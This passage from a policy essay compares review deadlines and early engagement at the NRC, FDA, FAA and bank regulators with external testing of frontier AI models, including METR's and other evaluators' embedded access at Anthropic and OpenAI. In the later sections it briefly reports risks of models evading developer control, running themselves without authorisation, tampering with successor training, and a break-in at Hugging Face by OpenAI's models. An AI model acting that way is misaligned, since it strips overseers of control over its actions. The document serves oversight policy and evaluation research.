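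In June 2024 the NRC planned 27 months for TerraPower's safety evaluation, nine fewer than its standard schedule, and the staff finished in 18. Early engagement may well explain the planned nine-month reduction, since the NRC had offered to cut at least six months in return for it. The executive order on reactor licensing can't explain that reduction because it came almost a year later.

The other nine months are harder to attribute. King credits a core team, extensive audits and shorter documents. POWER magazine reported that the NRC also linked its early draft of the evaluation to the pre-application discussions and continuing exchanges with TerraPower. The staff produced that draft in March 2025, before the order, so the review was already moving quickly.

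So TerraPower's early work may have saved nine months or more of formal review. But it may also have delayed the application, in which case the plant gained less time overall. In 2021 the company hoped to apply in August 2023 (World Nuclear News' *TerraPower circles 2023 for Natrium construction permit*), but it applied seven months later. With nine months saved in review, the permit came only two months sooner if the early talks caused the whole delay, and the full nine months sooner if the design would not have been ready any earlier without them.

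The staff reviewed 13 of TerraPower's topical reports alongside the application, so most of the approvals TerraPower sought in advance probably came after it had applied. The reports made the application quicker to review, but reviewing them also took staff time.

TerraPower is now repeating the process for its operating licence. It sent the NRC a new engagement plan in October 2025 and aims to apply by March 2028. The 29 months in between would also not count as part of the official review.

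#### What X-energy gained

X-energy's case makes it easier to separate the effect of early engagement from that of the executive order. When X-energy and Dow applied in March 2025, they expected a review of up to 30 months, six months shorter than the standard schedule. The NRC later set an 18-month schedule. X-energy attributed this partly to the quality of its application and its early engagement since 2018, according to Utility Dive. The American Public Power Association notes that the executive order required the 18-month limit.

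The companies already knew about their seven years of early work when they predicted 30 months. That work can plausibly explain the first six months of the saving, but the order better explains most of the other 12. The NRC had also seen the complete application by then, which may have made it more confident. Still, the staff might not have met the limit for an unfamiliar pebble-bed reactor without those years of preparation.

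### Early engagement with AI developers

AI testers can also start before the formal testing window. They could test earlier versions of the model, agree on methods and thresholds, and examine the developer's safety framework.

#### Earlier versions

Access during training lets testers connect their software, find effective prompts and practise attacks on the safeguards. In the hypothetical 30-day schedule for testing a model, the report was ready on day 27. It would be ready on day 19 if early access cut elicitation on the final version from ten days to two, safeguard attacks from ten to four, and test-recognition experiments from 14 to five.

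The testers would have saved eight days by doing 23 days' worth of tasks earlier. Those tasks still need staff and computing power, as NuScale's early work did, but they need not delay the model's launch because the developer is still training it then. The testers could also use the eight days for a second round of repairs and retesting.

A short readiness assessment would help even without early access to a nearly finished model. The developer and testers could check in advance that the model can use the testers' tools, that usage limits are high enough and that the documents are complete. With such a check, the US and UK institutes might have found o1's problems with tools before their limited testing time began.

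#### Methods and thresholds

A topical report on AI testing could cover which result would count as dangerous and how the developer would respond, as well as the tasks and computing budget. If both sides agreed to this before seeing any scores, the developer would find it harder to argue later that a bad result didn't matter.

#### Safety frameworks

Reviewers can examine an AI developer's safety framework before a particular model exists, much as the NRC can approve a reactor company's quality assurance programme before the company applies. They could ask how the developer protects its models from theft and which test results would trigger stronger safeguards.

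#### What agreements and laws provide

Current US arrangements cover parts of this. Anthropic has by agreement given CAISI and AISI access during development, but the voluntary federal framework of June 2026 gives the government no right to an earlier version of a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside assessors. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which can cover a model before its public release. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law requires developers to get their frameworks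 approved or to give outside testers early access to a model.

Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of training computation. The notification can come before training ends, so it is the nearest AI equivalent to a reactor company's letter of intent, except that it is compulsory.

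### Objections to starting early

If a developer changes a model after early testing, the results may not apply to the version it releases. Reactor reviewers have the same problem, so the NRC asks applicants to list any design changes that affect what the two sides settled beforehand. An AI developer could list its changes too, but it may not know how they affected the model. Extra training meant to improve coding, for example, might also make a model better at hacking. Testers would therefore have to repeat a sample of the early tests on the final version, and redo the full set if the results differed by more than an agreed margin. This would work well for abilities they had already measured, but it would not reveal new ones.

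Early involvement can also make reviewers less independent. People who helped design a safeguard may be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. The NRC tells companies not to ask its staff to choose among several approaches, because a regulator should not act as a consultant. It also gives much of its early feedback in public meetings or published letters. AI testers often work under confidentiality agreements and depend on the developer for access, so their independence is probably at greater risk.

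An AI testing body could assign one team to help the developer and another to judge the final model. The second team would be more independent, but it would need time to learn what the first already knew. Gilbert and colleagues report that reactor companies have lost informal understandings when the NRC assigned new reviewers. Written findings would reduce this problem because a new team could check the reasons for a decision without relying on the people who made it.

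The most difficult objection is that an AI company cannot reliably predict everything a model will be able to do after training, whereas a reactor company can describe its planned cooling system years before construction. The NRC's 2021 draft partly answers this. It says that an early reactor design may be too incomplete for firm conclusions on some safety topics, but that most of the topics it recommends concern methods or the fundamentals of the design. AI testers could likewise agree on how to measure hacking ability without knowing how well the next model will score.

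Tests agreed in advance could not target dangers that nobody had foreseen, so some of the final testing window would need to stay free for open-ended exploration. The agreed tests would also need updating, for example when testing with a larger token budget revealed abilities that a smaller budget had missed.

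## What deadlines do to the quality of approvals

A company that talks to its regulator early gets some of the work done before the formal review starts. A deadline limits how long the regulator can spend on the rest. The NRC has reviewed too few reactors to measure statistically how deadlines affect safety, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of new drugs under fixed deadlines, and researchers have checked how many later had problems.

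### The clocks for new drugs

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has promised in return to decide 90% of applications on time. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), the FDA has six months to review a "priority" drug, which offers a significant improvement or treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy. It originally had 12 months for other drugs, cut to ten in 1997. Since 2012, the review period for most novel drugs has started only after a 60-day check of the application.

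No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. But Congress has to renew the fees periodically, and an agency that kept missing its targets could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff. A late decision no longer counts towards the target, so managers have less reason to hurry it than to hurry the next one.

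Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review in each month. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it was much less likely again. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the deadlines existed. For other drugs, the peak first came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

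### Whether the hurried drugs were less safe

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. A drug had a serious problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. In the paper's original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

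FDA economists, among them Clark Nardinelli, found mistakes in the data and challenged the result. Daniel Carpenter conceded that the study had left out four or five warnings but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that, after corrections, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The odds of a problem (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore about 3.4 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, down from about 5.3 times in the original version.

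Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so the two sides argued over individual warnings. If four of the 13 had been errors, the comparison would have been 10% against 5%, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

The 2011 study covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts. The result held when Carpenter and colleagues matched each group with similar drugs from the other, although matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

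FDA researchers then reached a different answer. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The researchers found no association between the timing of the review and either outcome. Two of the five had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending an earlier position, as Carpenter was. With so few withdrawals, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. It also left out drugs submitted in the first years of the deadlines, when the agency had the least practice with them.

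A more basic problem with all of these comparisons is that a drug approved in the tenth month had a longer review than one approved in the fifth. If drugs approved near the deadline cause more trouble, the reason may be that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, whether or not anyone rushes them.

#### Rushing in December

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studies approvals around dates that have nothing to do with the drug. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, nearly twice what an even spread across months would give. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. No law sets a deadline on these dates,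 but regulators seem to want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. With the fullest set of controls, the American estimate was only weakly significant, while the European estimate was statistically stronger. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies timed weak applications to fall due in December, and found that drugs due that month had no more adverse effects than others. The excess was among drugs that regulators approved in December, rather than those due then, and it was larger in years when that month was especially busy.

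They estimate that this causes at least 1,400 extra deaths a year. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had 1,200 reports of adverse effects. If these drugs each have 20% more reports, that adds about 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% would be deaths. The estimate is very rough because a report records only someone's suspicion that a drug did harm, and widely used drugs get more reports.

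The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established. The link to later safety problems is likely but disputed, and its size is uncertain. None of these studies shows that a 10-month deadline is less safe than a 12-month one, because they compare drugs reviewed under the same rules.

#### What gets hurried

If rushing does harm, some of it may come from the last steps of a review, when the FDA settles the label that tells doctors the right dose and which patients should avoid the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It is unclear whether the agency consulted them even less for drugs approved just before a deadline, because the difference was significant in only one of the researchers'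 two models.

A hurried reviewer may therefore be right to approve a drug but still attach the wrong warnings. A regulator could guard against this by setting an internal deadline for the label before the final weeks of the review. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping monthly approvals at twice the recent average, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved in a year-end rush.

The FDA has recently tried much shorter reviews. Its former commissioner, Marty Makary, started a pilot that gave selected drugs a review of one to two months. Peter Stein, former head of the agency's office of new drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot. The agency had awarded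 22 vouchers under the pilot, but none since Makary left in May, although the health department says the pilot is still running (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). It is too early to compare the safety of these drugs with that of others.

### MCAS and Boeing's schedule

Many people blame haste for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The time pressure came from Boeing, which was trying to catch up with Airbus's A320neo. The FAA had no fixed deadline for certifying the MAX, and the process took 57 months.

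The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control function that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed turns. It acted only when it detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

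In 2016, after flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight. It raised the limit on each stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees and removed the requirement that g-force be high before MCAS activated. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger a movement about four times as large as before, and MCAS could repeat it after the pilot had corrected it.

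#### What the FAA knew

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that described the change. In March 2016, Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

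The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assumptions allowed four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

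#### What the investigations found about pressure

The House committee listed production pressure among the main causes of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had cut hours from its simulator work and flight-test support to save money. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor extension of an older system. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

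The Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It also found signs of undue pressure on those employees. But its main criticism of the MCAS review was that Boeing's information had reached the FAA in fragments, so nobody at the agency assessed the function as a whole. The reviewers thought that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because MCAS used the tail surface in a new way.

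Haste therefore seems to explain Boeing's decisions better than the FAA's failure to catch them. Boeing might have reassessed MCAS properly after expanding it if it had been in less of a hurry and had less money at stake in pilot training. But another year would probably not have helped the FAA's engineers, because they were reviewing an out-of-date description of the system. Boeing's authorised staff were best placed to correct that description, but they worked for Boeing, which had a schedule to keep.

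The FDA can extend its deadline by three months if a drug company submits a major amendment during the review, an option that would have been useful here. The extension lets reviewers examine a late change without taking time from the rest of the review, but only if the company reports the change.

#### A deadline for the manufacturer

In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress gave manufacturers a two-year deadline. Once it passed, the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings so pilots can see which problem is most urgent. The 737 does not have one. By late 2022 the FAA had approved neither the 737-7 nor the 737-10, and Boeing had said it might cancel the 737-10 if it had to redesign the cockpit.

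Congress lifted the deadline that December, over the objections of some victims' relatives. In return, it required Boeing to equip the whole MAX fleet with another source of data on the wing's angle to the air and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

The exemption had a safety benefit, because the FAA no longer had to choose between finishing in a hurry and forcing a redesign. It then spent more than three and a half years on the two aircraft. But both new airliners entered the market without the alerting system that Congress had thought necessary in 2020, and manufacturers may take the next such deadline less seriously.

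### The dispute over the NRC's 18-month limit

In September 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the 18-month schedules were "timelines we are challenging ourselves to meet". He also said that the agency would not issue a decision "if it's not safe" and would take more time if it had to (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

Nieh's policy is sensible, but it is looser than President Trump's executive order, which allows the deadline to be paused only for the applicant's failings. If the staff came up with a hard question of their own in month 17, Nieh's policy would let them continue past the deadline, while the order would not. The agency has not had to choose between them publicly, because it kept to its schedules for all three advanced-reactor permits of 2026.

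Critics doubt that the NRC could choose freely. In a September 2026 report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly by making it submit new regulations to the White House. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC follows general policy like other agencies but makes "our regulatory decisions" itself. White House review of a rule is different from White House control over a particular reactor. Still, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and Hanson said he was given no cause. Other commissioners would presumably keep his dismissal in mind when considering whether to miss a deadline.

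Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, warned in 2025 that a regulator without independence from politics and industry puts the public at risk of an accident. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further, saying the orders virtually guaranteed a serious accident or release of radiation. That prediction seems too strong, since the Atomic Energy Act still requires adequate protection and each plant still needs an operating licence. Lyman's narrower objection to Kemmerer, about adding a containment after construction has begun, is harder to answer because it concerns what a fast permit postpones.

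#### How far the drug evidence applies

Like the FDA, the NRC has money at stake, because the fee caps in the executive order could leave it short of funds if a review ran long. But the FDA is allowed to miss its target for one drug in ten, while the order allows no such share of late decisions. The FDA's deadlines also came with user fees that helped it hire more reviewers, whereas fee caps do not pay for extra staff.

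The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent advisory committee, and the FDA consulted its committees less often after it got deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on drug approvals, reports suggestions that such committees reduce uncertainty and make controversial decisions more legitimate. An agency short of time may see their meetings as easy to cut because the benefit is hard to measure.

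If the drug findings applied exactly to reactors, the permits to worry about would be those issued just before the deadline, such as Long Mott's, rather than Clinch River's, which came four months early. Three permits are far too few to test this.

None of the three plants has operated, so their safety records can't settle the dispute, and this may remain so for decades. If a weak review raised a reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, ten such reactors running for 20 years would have an expected 0.02 accidents instead of 0.002. Most likely there would be no accidents either way, so the weak review would appear to have worked.

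The reviews could provide better evidence sooner. The NRC could publish how many safety questions it deferred from each construction permit to the operating licence, and how many of those later required changes to something already built. Formal dissents by its staff would also be useful, particularly any about lack of time.

### The cost of delay

Slow reviews also do harm. When the FDA takes an extra year to approve a drug that works, some patients die whom the drug could have saved. These deaths are less visible than those from a bad drug, because nobody can say which patients would have lived. For decades, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve good drugs than about it rejecting them.

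The user-fee system made drug reviews much faster. According to KFF Health News, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the 1992 law. Deadlines were not the only cause, since the fees also paid for more reviewers.

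Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under this system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs approved under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. If these estimates are roughly right, the system did more good than harm even if hurried approvals were less safe. Carpenter and colleagues themselves accept that deadlines may have had a net benefit, and Cohen and colleagues note that faster review could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious.

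Whether a deadline does more good than harm depends on the product. Suppose a deadline brings a drug to patients ten months sooner but raises the chance of a serious hidden fault from 5% to 15%, and that such a fault would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed it. The added risk would cause 100 deaths on average. If the drug saves 600 lives a year, releasing it ten months sooner saves 500 lives, far more than the added risk takes. If it is only slightly better than existing drugs and saves 60 lives a year, the earlier release saves 50, and the deadline does more harm than good. This is a good reason to set shorter deadlines for important drugs, as the FDA does, though these may also be the drugs reviewers know least about.

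The people harmed by reactor delays include those who breathe smoke from coal plants that a new reactor could have replaced. But a faster permit helps them only if the permit is holding up construction. Dow, for instance, has not yet decided whether to build at Long Mott.

Deadlines can also cut waste. A manager with an 18-month deadline would have had a good reason to drop the NRC's question to NuScale about tritium. Some time savings need not reduce scrutiny. Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, says AI tools are shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

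A deadline does not help anyone tell waste from necessary work. An agency that cannot compare its spending with the risks, as the NRC could not during the NuScale review, might drop either the tritium question or the one about the emergency valves. It would do better to rank its questions by risk before setting the deadline.

### When the time runs out

The effect of a deadline depends a great deal on what happens if the regulator misses it.

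| Kind of deadline | Example | If time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by default | US drug law from 1938 to 1962 | The company may sell the product |
| Duty to answer | FDA user-fee targets; the NRC's 18 months | The product stays unapproved, and the regulator may lose money or standing |
| Deadline for the applicant | The 2022 cockpit-alerting deadline | The applicant must meet a stricter rule |
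| Informal target | The end of the year | Nothing |

Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate. To stop the drug from going on sale automatically, she had to keep telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By the time the company withdrew the application, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

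Under approval by default, the public bears all the risk of an unfinished review. The company also gains by answering the regulator's questions slowly and submitting incomplete data, as long as the regulator doesn't object in time. Approval by default may be reasonable for products that are rarely dangerous and easy to recall, but it is poorly suited to those whose worst failures are irreversible.

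A deadline that only requires an answer is much safer, because the regulator can still refuse. The FDA also meets its target when it tells a company that it cannot approve the application in its present form. Even so, reviewers face more pressure to approve than to refuse. Cohen and colleagues point out that an approval counts immediately as output, while its harms may take years to appear, and that companies and patients protest much more loudly about a rejection. A regulator could offset this by giving reviewers the same credit for a well-supported refusal as for an approval, and by publishing its reasons whenever it needs more time.

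The 30 days in the US government's voluntary AI framework most resemble the 1938 deadline, except that the testers have no power to object.

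## Continuous supervision in place of a check at launch

Deadlines are hardest on reviewers who cannot start until the product arrives. Under continuous supervision, reviewers have ongoing access to a developer and do much of their work before the product is ready to launch. The NRC and the FAA combine this kind of supervision with formal approvals. The NRC has kept resident inspectors at operating reactors since the late 1970s, and the FAA has inspectors in Boeing's factories. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

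### What standing access saves

Suppose a team needs four weeks to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, then two weeks to examine each new model. If it gets only three weeks before a launch, it won't finish learning how the developer works. Anthropic made 11 main releases between January and early December 2026. A team that started afresh for each one would need 66 weeks, more than a year. A team that stayed would need 26 weeks, or 36 if it took a week to catch up on changes before each of the ten later releases. Real testers remember some of what they learned on earlier visits, so the saving would be smaller.

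METR did some of its work this way before it had staff inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than particular models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models.

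METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reporting on automated research more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on this subject in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section used a staff survey that METR found weak because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR then reviewed the August version, this time with extensive internal data to check it against.

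### Harm before release

In a post that Axios quoted in July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with harmful aims of its own to do damage during training or internal tests. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public deployment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that might run itself inside the company without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to a warning, which tests of the model alone can't show. Apollo says tests on the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the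 problem arose much earlier.

If Hobbhahn is right, a longer testing window is only a partial solution. Suppose a developer's staff use a new model for ten weeks before its release. Outside testers given access 30 days before release would start almost six weeks after the staff did. If the company never released the model, the testers would get no access.

His argument is strongest for models that might act against their developer. Release still matters a great deal for misuse, since most criminals can't use a model until it is public. Testers therefore need time before launch to attack the safeguards, but they also need to see what happens earlier.

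### How bank examiners work

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and cited banking as a precedent. American regulators examine insured banks every 12 to 18 months, and keep dedicated teams on the largest banks all year. By law, examiners can see a bank's books and records. They read board papers and internal audits, check samples of loans and question the bank's estimates of its own risks. They rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market changes.

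If examiners find a weakness, they can tell the bank in writing to fix it. The regulator can follow up with a binding order, fine the bank, remove executives or restrict its business. For example, the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's size from 2018 to 2025. In the worst cases, the authority that chartered a bank can close it. Ratings and examination reports are confidential, partly because a bad one could make depositors panic.

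#### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors knew about problems in both areas. In late 2021, they issued six findings about the bank's ability to cope with withdrawals. In three successive annual examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on this until November 2022.

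In the summer of 2022 they downgraded the bank's management and began preparing an enforcement action. They had still not issued it in March 2023, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review attributed the delay partly to a supervisory culture in which staff felt they had to gather more evidence before acting.

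Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), its main federal supervisor, concluded that it should have acted sooner and more forcefully. It also reported that since 2020 an average of about 40% of its New York posts for supervising large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

About 16 months passed between the six findings and Silicon Valley Bank's failure. At the median pace of one main release every six weeks, an AI developer would launch 11 models in that time. If supervisors of AI developers took as long to act on a finding about a model, the developer would already have replaced that model many times.

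### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information but cannot veto METR's reports.

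Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

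#### The assessment of November 2026

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its first major assessment based on this kind of access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

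METR staff began the work on 12 August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work. At 40 hours a week per person, that is about 1,100 hours, less than half of the 2,400 in the hypothetical three-week test. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

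METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

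METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It considered this estimate highly uncertain, partly because other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders with access only to public models could not have done all of this. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and figures on Anthropic's training methods and computing power.

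METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

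In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow further progress. It said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

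They have good reason to want more, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

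A regulator might be able to see the missing evidence without making it public, as bank examiners do. Anthropic's commercial concern is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to an official who is legally required to keep it secret.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Most of the detail comes from the evaluators' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash in the table means these sources give no information.

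| Evaluator | Staff and length | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to evade their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | — |
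| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | — | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | — |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in the training run, along with records of its behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring. It can then look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed and try to trace when it began, which a tester who saw only the finished model could not do.

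Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

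Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

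The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, so it may find the kind of pre-release danger that Hobbhahn describes. The ban would then keep that finding from the public, though the board committee would learn of it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but thought they fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Judging by Transluce's own account, that criticism seems fair in its case. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. The pilots may still lead to something better, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

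### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole European Union, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access through an API or hand over source code.

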